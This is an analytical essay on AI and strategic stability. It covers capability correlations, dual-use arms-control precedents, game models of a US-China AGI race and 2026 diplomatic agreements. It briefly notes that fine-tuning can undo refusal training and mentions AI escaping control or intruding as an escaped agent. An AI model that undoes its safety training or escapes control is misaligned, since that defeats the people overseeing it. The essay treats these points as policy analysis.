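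But these correlations don't prove that developers have to improve every skill at once. Suppose a company has two unrelated teams, one for programming and one for chemistry, and its yearly models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both subjects. The correlation is perfect, yet the company could have closed the chemistry team after the first year without slowing its progress in programming. Zhu partly corrected for this by removing from each score whatever the model's release date predicted. On a related measure, the leading dimension's share then fell from 74.5 to about 60 percent, so general progress over time explains only part of the pattern.

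The connection may also be loosening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one dimension explained 92 percent of the variation in scores on four tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models released from September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length, it explained only 64 percent. But the second figure comes from only four models, and Zhu's larger and newer sample still has one dominant dimension.

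None of these studies tested the two skills that worry strategists most, finding software flaws and doing AI research. These skills probably improve together, because both require a model to read and write code well. Anthropic uses its Claude models to speed up its research, and a Claude model helped researchers weaken a proposed digital signature method. A company could hardly remove the skill of finding flaws and still sell a good programming assistant, since a programmer has to find a flaw before fixing it. Detailed knowledge of dangerous diseases should be easier to leave out, because few customers need it.

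### Removing, restricting and withholding a skill

Removing a dangerous skill from a model would reassure a rival more than limiting who can use it, because even the model's owner would lose the skill. But removal is hard to do reliably. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the skill in place, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training. Hickey notes that fine-tuning, a further round of training on specialized data, takes far less data than the original training. A government could therefore add a military skill to a civilian model cheaply and secretly.

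Restricting access is easier, but it addresses a different danger. OpenAI's planned limits on its Astra model may keep the strongest cyber abilities from criminals for a while, but they do little to reassure China, because OpenAI still has those abilities and the US government could ask for them. Withholding research has the same problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses they found in cryptography before telling the public.

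A company can withhold one capability of a general-purpose model from its customers more easily than a state can show a rival that it isn't using that capability.

### Why states accepted nuclear inspectors but not satellite inspectors

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, compares 24 military technologies on two dimensions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on how alike the two look, whether producers make them the same way, whether their owners deploy them in similar places, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

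| | Outsiders can tell military from civilian uses | Outsiders can't easily tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Satellites before 1970, long-range rockets since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear technology, long-range rockets before 1970: inspectors must look closely but learn little else |
| **Many uses** | Aircraft and warships: inspectors could learn too much but don't need to look closely | Cyber tools, satellites since 1970 and probably AI: the "dead zone", where inspectors must look closely and would learn too much |

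A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. States accepted these inspections because nuclear plants are largely isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no wider military risk. Aircraft are much more common than nuclear plants, but fighters look different from airliners, so a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe could limit when and where inspectors went.

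Satellites moved into the dead zone as they improved. In 1967, the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could tell Soviet satellites apart. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also approach one to destroy it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could disclose too much.

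Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult, since inspectors might have to examine a system's code to learn its purpose and could discover what else it does. But they place AI in the dead zone by argument rather than by studying its history. Their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and AI arguably belongs with these. The data contain 29 cases, with some technologies counted twice because they changed position, and only five cases fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, where it is hard to see what states would have gained from a treaty. Another is biotechnology, which does have a treaty, but without inspections.

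The history of satellites is better evidence, because the same two countries reached an agreement before the technology changed and failed to reach one afterwards. Worsening relations could instead explain the failure, but by the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the first talks had already stalled over what counted as a weapon.

### A cartel to keep military AI recognizable

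Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over the same period. In 1964, the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, both countries had put missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

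In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately separating military from civilian AI. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set rules that made AI in weapons visibly different from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips and isolated networks, or record their reasoning in a form people could check. Members would audit these systems and supply military AI only to countries that followed the rules. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments are major customers. Similarly, American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year.

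Neither country separated its missiles from its space rockets to help arms control, which weakens the rocket precedent. The designs differed because armed forces wanted missiles that could survive an attack, while space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads. With AI, armed forces and companies mostly want the same design. An army benefits from the best commercial model, and a special military version would cost more and might work less well. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect AI to make conversion faster, so that an army could turn a network of farm drones into a reconnaissance force within hours.

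Governments could also leave out watermarks more easily than silos. A government that disguised its missiles by putting them on ordinary launch pads would have made them easier to destroy, which would have weakened its own deterrent. A military AI system works just as well without a watermark, so inspectors couldn't conclude that an unmarked system was civilian, although they could confirm that a marked one was military.

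The cartel would also do little about the capabilities that frighten rivals most. A government that fears automated AI research, or a model that can break into its military networks, fears the civilian model itself, and clearly marking the weapons wouldn't change that. Vaynman and Volpe concede that their plan works only if nobody can keep a secret lead for long, if cheating brings little advantage, and if the first state with artificial general intelligence can't use it to eliminate its adversaries. The plan is more promising for weapons such as cruise missiles, which outsiders can still recognize but which increasingly share software with small commercial drones.

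### What electricity suggests about AI

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to study how general-purpose technologies change military power. Electricity affected communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, but the changes took decades. It also strengthened armed forces indirectly, by making factories more productive. Russia's armed forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, and kept pace with Britain in submarines. But Russia's electrical industry was too weak to support the same progress across all its forces. Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

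This history supports the critic in one respect. Nobody in 1890 could have said whether electricity would be stabilizing, because most of its military uses didn't exist yet. Any list of AI capabilities drawn up now will also miss some that later prove important. But governments could limit warships that depended on electricity without first deciding whether electricity itself was stabilizing. In treaties of 1922 and 1930, the main naval powers capped the tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers but didn't restrict the electrical equipment inside them.

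The comparison with electricity is less helpful on timing. Electrification was slow partly because factories had to replace machinery and reorganize production. AI-designed missiles and ships will face similar delays, but hacking tools won't. Strategists who rely on the comparison may therefore overestimate how long they have to adapt to AI's effects on cyber operations, even if they are right about armies and navies.

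### The 1932 attempt to ban offensive weapons

Governments had trouble separating offensive weapons from defensive ones long before AI. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, delegates tried to identify the weapons most useful for attack so that they could abolish or limit them. Delegations tended to classify their own weapons as defensive. Britain and the United States, which had the largest navies, considered submarines offensive and battleships defensive, while several weaker naval powers argued the reverse. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one was looking at. Committees of experts couldn't settle the question, and the conference failed.

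The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this question by limiting particular types of ship, whatever their purpose. Vaynman and Volpe note that these treaties had no inspections. Intelligence services could still check compliance because warships had large guns and heavy armor that merchant ships lacked.

Political scientists later generalized the doubts of 1932. Hickey, citing a 1984 critique by Jack Levy, notes that scholars have found theories of offensive and defensive technology vague, hard to apply and uncertain as predictors. Levy pointed out that writers used the same terms for different things, such as the ease of seizing territory and the incentive to strike first. A missile in a vulnerable silo can't seize territory, but it gives both sides a reason to strike first. Keir Lieber argues in *War and the Engineers* that politics explains war better than technology does.

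Levy's criticism applies less to Schelling's test because the test concerns only the incentive to strike first. An analyst can ask whether a submarine would survive an attack without deciding whether it is an offensive weapon. Lieber's objection is harder to answer. Classifying a weapon as stabilizing or destabilizing describes a pressure on governments, but a government with strong political reasons for war or peace may ignore it.

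### What governments could classify instead

According to Hickey, an outsider can best tell military from civilian AI when someone connects a model to military hardware. An outsider can learn very little from training data and algorithms, somewhat more from compute, and less from finished models as they become more general. He recalls that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to put Aegis missile defenses in the Black Sea because they would have done little against Russian missiles. This limitation made it believable that the defenses were meant for Iran.

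Hickey therefore prefers limits on weapons to limits on models. This approach suits capabilities that need special equipment, such as finding submarines or intercepting missiles. States could cap the number of underwater drones or orbiting interceptors, whatever software they ran. A 1987 treaty similarly banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers without regulating the computers inside them. Limiting the software would be much harder, because the owner could change it after the inspectors left. But limits on equipment do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no distinctive equipment.

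Compute is a better unit for addressing the fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead. That fear concerns AI's general ability, so it helps that skills tend to rise together, because one measure can then stand for many. Daley considers an agreement under which states would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute. He calls compute a warning indicator, not a measure of capability, and expects it to become less useful. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, after three years a run just under the threshold could achieve what had once taken eight times as much compute. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. Capping compute, rather than requiring states to declare it, would restrict medical research along with weapons research.

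A limit on pace, such as a required wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, applies no matter how developers achieved the improvement. But someone has to decide when a model is much stronger, and an average score across skills is a good guide only while those skills rise together. If one of ten skills improves by 50 points and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 5. If Krakauer is right that skills are becoming less closely linked, a company could make a dangerous advance in AI research that barely raised the average.

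Access rules work best against criminals and small groups, because rival governments all want to keep dangerous tools away from such groups. These rules rarely reassure a rival government unless it also gets something protective, such as a software patch.

Governments can also classify particular acts, such as automating a nuclear launch or breaking into a rival's warning system. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behavior instead of limiting capabilities, so that states need to observe only the effects of an action. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took this approach by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, which an army could hide more easily than their use.

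The drawback is that other states can respond only after the damage. This may be acceptable for an intrusion into an ordinary military network, which the victim can often detect and repair, but not for an automated nuclear launch, where the first visible sign of a violation might be the launch itself. To check a ban on automated launch, a rival would need peacetime evidence of how orders reach the weapons, which is among the information nuclear powers are least willing to share.

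## What published frameworks conclude, from 2018 to 2026

Most published work on AI and strategic stability recommends keeping machines out of nuclear launch decisions. Beyond that, the frameworks agree on much less. Some assess particular military uses of AI, others the race to build advanced AI, and their evidence ranges from workshop discussions to mathematical models.

### AI in nuclear forces

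*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, is one of the first frameworks and draws on workshops RAND held with specialists in AI and nuclear security. It looks ahead to 2040 and concentrates on AI that tracks and targets an enemy's missiles and AI that advises leaders on whether to escalate. Some workshop participants thought these jobs were too hard for AI, some thought nobody should trust AI with them, and others worried mainly that an enemy would trick it. Geist and Lohn concluded that AI could weaken strategic stability by 2040 even if it improved only modestly, partly because governments react to what they think a rival can do.

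The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) studied the question by region in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, three volumes of essays published in 2019 and 2020 on the Euro-Atlantic area, East Asia and South Asia. In a final report in 2020, SIPRI expected the effect of AI to depend on how each state adopted it and how rivals interpreted its adoption. SIPRI also warned that a state might take dangerous precautions merely because it believed AI could defeat its retaliatory forces. Comparing regions is useful because the same system can affect them differently. A missile fired between India and Pakistan arrives within minutes, so an AI warning system would give leaders there much less extra time than it would give leaders watching for missiles from another continent.

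In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 report for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre classified possible agreements rather than weapons, and favored those that would make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. One was an agreement on how autonomous vehicles should behave near each other, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They also proposed strict human control over nuclear launches and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. They based their case on Cold War precedents and the known failures of machine learning. RAND Europe's *Strategic Competition in the Age of AI* (2024), a broader study for the British government, examined both the risks and opportunities of military AI and recommended combining national adoption with international rules.

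In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) stay closest to the Cold War test. They examine hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, space systems and AI. For each technology, they ask whether it could help a state strike first, disrupt an enemy's command systems, or protect its own ability to retaliate. After reviewing Western and Chinese writing and surveying experts from several countries, they expect these technologies to weaken strategic stability in the coming years.

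Their explanation centers on damage limitation, the attempt to reduce the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country by destroying enemy weapons before launch or shooting them down afterwards. Leaders, especially American ones, dislike being vulnerable, so they look for technology that would make them less so. A rival can't easily tell damage limitation from preparation for a first strike.

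Ellison and colleagues list both missile defense and delegating launch authority to junior officers or machines among the ways to protect the ability to retaliate. An analyst therefore can't treat every measure that protects this ability as stabilizing.

The HCSS survey is better evidence of what experts fear than of how likely a war is. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has much evidence about nuclear war, and recall the RAND strategist Alain Enthoven telling a general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. They wanted to find subjects that Europe and China could discuss, and concluded that both sides were perhaps worried enough to support steps to reduce risk. They suggest that European states limit AI in decisions about the use of force without waiting for China, to show that they are willing to cooperate. But shared worry doesn't always lead to restraint,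 since governments that fear a technology mainly because the other side may get it also have a reason to get it first.

### How the race itself became the subject

Around 2025, many analysts shifted their focus from AI in nuclear forces to the competition to build the most advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd at RAND, reflects this shift. Its five problems are weapons that give a sudden decisive advantage, wider shifts in national power, non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states.

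This list classifies problems rather than capabilities, and only the first and last problems directly concern the incentive to attack. It is most useful for showing how solving one problem can worsen another. A government that races to get the decisive weapon first makes its rivals more afraid, and one that releases its models openly to reassure other countries may also help terrorists. The paper argues about what officials should prepare for but doesn't estimate how likely each problem is.

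Several developments changed the field. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, recall that a decade ago few people expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in their lifetimes. Since then, chatbots have made general-purpose AI familiar, and leading companies have openly made AGI their goal. Governments also began to treat AI as a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites American controls on chip exports from 2022 and a July 2025 White House plan that stressed national leadership.

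Donors may also have affected which questions received attention. RAND set up a center for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, and the donors that supported the research by Abraham and colleagues include Open Philanthropy and Longview, which also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

When analysts turned to the AI race, they needed different tools. The MAIM proposal, Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attack, and Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy are all about how a state might respond to a rival's progress before any new weapon exists.

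### One game model worked through

Abraham and colleagues model the race as a simultaneous choice by two countries. Each can develop artificial general intelligence at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. Exactly one country will get it first and receive A, and the other will receive B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

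The paper gives no values for these quantities, so as an illustration, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. If both countries are cautious, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. A country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance of being first, so it expects 80 minus the cost, while its cautious rival expects 40 minus the cost. The table gives one country's expected payoff when the cost is 10 and when it is 30.

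| Country's choice | Cost 10, rival cautious | Cost 10, rival accelerates | Cost 30, rival cautious | Cost 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Acceleration | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, acceleration pays better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although both would have got 60 by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious won't hold because each side gains by breaking it. At a cost of 30, a country does best by copying its rival. If both are cautious, neither gains by changing, but the same is true if both accelerate. The general condition for the dilemma is

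(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains in expected benefits by accelerating while its rival is cautious. Here it is 20.

When the cost is above 20, the remaining obstacle is doubt about the rival. A country should be cautious only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above

(0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

To choose caution, a government must be at least 67 percent confident that its rival will also be cautious if the cost is 30, but only 20 percent confident if the cost is 100. Greater danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided both governments recognize the danger. When the cost is only slightly above 20, caution requires near certainty about the rival, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

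The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the country that comes second can soon use the technology too, so that B is 80 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating falls from 20 to 5, and even a loss of 10 is enough to end the dilemma. If instead cutting corners barely helps, so that x is 0.45, the gain is 4. A reader who doubts that being first matters much, or that cutting corners helps a country win, can accept the mathematics and still reject the conclusion about the United States and China.

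The model also assumes that the cost is the same whoever wins. If one country accelerates but its cautious rival gets there first, both still bear the full cost, even though the resulting AI is the safer kind. The result changes if the cost applies only when an accelerated program wins. Against a rival that accelerates, caution is then worth 40 − 0.75c and acceleration 60 − c, so caution is better when the cost is above 80. A government that put the cost that high would hold back even if its rival didn't, and would not need verification. The original assumption fits a cost such as a war caused by the race, while the alternative fits a cost such as an AI escaping control.

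In a second version, the countries choose again each round until artificial general intelligence arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the first case, where the cost is 10, suppose each country earns 3 a round if both are cautious, 2 if both accelerate, and 5 if it accelerates alone. They agree to be cautious, and if either cheats, both accelerate from then on. If the technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and cheating about 73. At 50 percent, keeping it is worth 63 and cheating 63.5. So the agreement holds when both governments think the technology is some way off and narrowly fails when they think it is close.

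In this version, the countries' choices don't affect the chance of arrival. Acceleration changes who gets there first but not when, although real developers accelerate largely to get there sooner. If cheating also brought the end of the game closer, there would be less time to punish it, and the agreement would be weaker than estimated here.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. It starts with a single round in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. It then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes accumulating dangers, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread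 of the technology.

The two RAND models thus differ on repetition, which can support cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but adds to the instability in Root's. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries cannot attack each other and can punish a cheat only by speeding up their own programs. In Root's, countries can sabotage each other, and where they can also strike first, a government may not survive long enough to benefit from patience. In both models, though, cooperation depends on how much governments fear dangers they share.

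### Where the frameworks agree and what they rest on

| Framework | What it judges | Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn (2018) | AI for targeting and for advising leaders | Effect on nuclear stability by 2040 | Expert workshops | Could be destabilizing even with modest progress |
| SIPRI (2019–2020) | AI in nuclear forces, by region | Effect on strategic stability and nuclear risk | Essays by regional experts | Depends on adoption and on rivals' beliefs |
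| Horowitz and Scharre (2021) | Possible agreements on military AI | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings | Historical precedents, technical limits of AI | Start with modest, practical measures |
| RAND Europe (2024) | Military AI in general | Strategic risks and opportunities | Existing research, expert views | Both; governments should shape adoption and rules |
| Ellison and colleagues (2025) | Five technologies, including AI | Effect on second-strike capability | Literature, expert survey | Mostly destabilizing |
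| Mitre and Predd (2025) | Problems raised by artificial general intelligence | Importance to US national security | Argument | Five problems that strategy must address together |
| Abraham and colleagues (2025) | The choice to accelerate | Gain from being first against shared cost | Formal model | Racing or possible cooperation, depending on the inputs |
| Root (2026) | Cooperation, sabotage and attack | Which choice pays best | Series of formal models | Unstable unless shared dangers are large |

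The frameworks on nuclear forces agree that a rival's beliefs can do as much harm as a real capability, and that governments should exchange more information. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because specialists in this small field read one another's work and attend the same workshops, and RAND or its European branch produced five of the eight frameworks in the table. Still, Geist and Lohn reached their conclusion even though their participants disagreed about what AI could do, so it is more robust than a forecast about any one system.

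Formal models have the opposite weakness. The conclusions of Abraham and colleagues follow from their assumptions, but the values of A, B and c don't come from observing real governments. They acknowledge this and list about a dozen assumptions that future work might change. One is that both countries see the benefits and dangers the same way. If the United States put the cost at 10 and China put it at 30, China would be willing to match American caution, but the United States would accelerate anyway, and China would then do the same.

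Games with human or AI players show how people or models behave under particular rules. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI described, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, much as Root's single-round model predicts. Kenneth Payne's language models seldom backed down in simulated nuclear crises. But designers choose the options and the rewards, so a game that makes sabotage easy will tend to produce it. Games like these are more useful for finding moves that analysts overlooked than for estimating how often anyone would make them.

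The frameworks disagree most sharply about speed. Abraham and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so it is natural to expect a large gap between coming first and coming second. Mazarr expects progress in small steps, which would keep that gap narrow. Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project on AI and nuclear risk in November 2026. Its launch paper argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more for reducing nuclear risk than how fast AI progresses, because they have to fit it into training, doctrine and routines. Since this takes years, an agreement reached now wouldn't be obsolete within months.

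Like the comparison with electricity, that argument is more convincing for warning systems and command procedures than for cyberattacks, and it doesn't address the fear that a rival will suddenly pull ahead in research. The older subject therefore still needs its own frameworks. Perry World House expects agreements to be easier where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than in most other parts of either field. One reason is that much AI testing is commercial and already public, so governments can refer to it without exposing classified programs.

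### What governments have done

China soon accepted the American proposal of September 2026 for warnings about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had presented it to Vice Premier He Lifeng during trade talks in New York, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited the White House. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By 26 September, both governments had announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

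*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both the American and Chinese announcements, which match closely. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again, Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing AI and create a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because an intrusion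 by an escaped AI agent requires someone who can identify the agent within hours, and a trade official may not know whom to ask.

It isn't clear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention a session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. The leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

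The Shenzhen agreement goes beyond the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Bessent spoke of involving humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also of "major military actions" and operations. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

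Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and see more of what the other is doing, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. The September measures don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. Lonergan also notes that the two governments have somewhat different concerns, since China's leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security.

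Her distinction fits the preemption inequality, since a call about an incident can make a government think an attack is less likely but doesn't change the payoffs from striking or waiting. In that respect, governments have acted on the kind of advice Horowitz and Scharre gave in 2021 but have hardly acted on the newer work about the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said after the meeting that American companies had to keep their lead.
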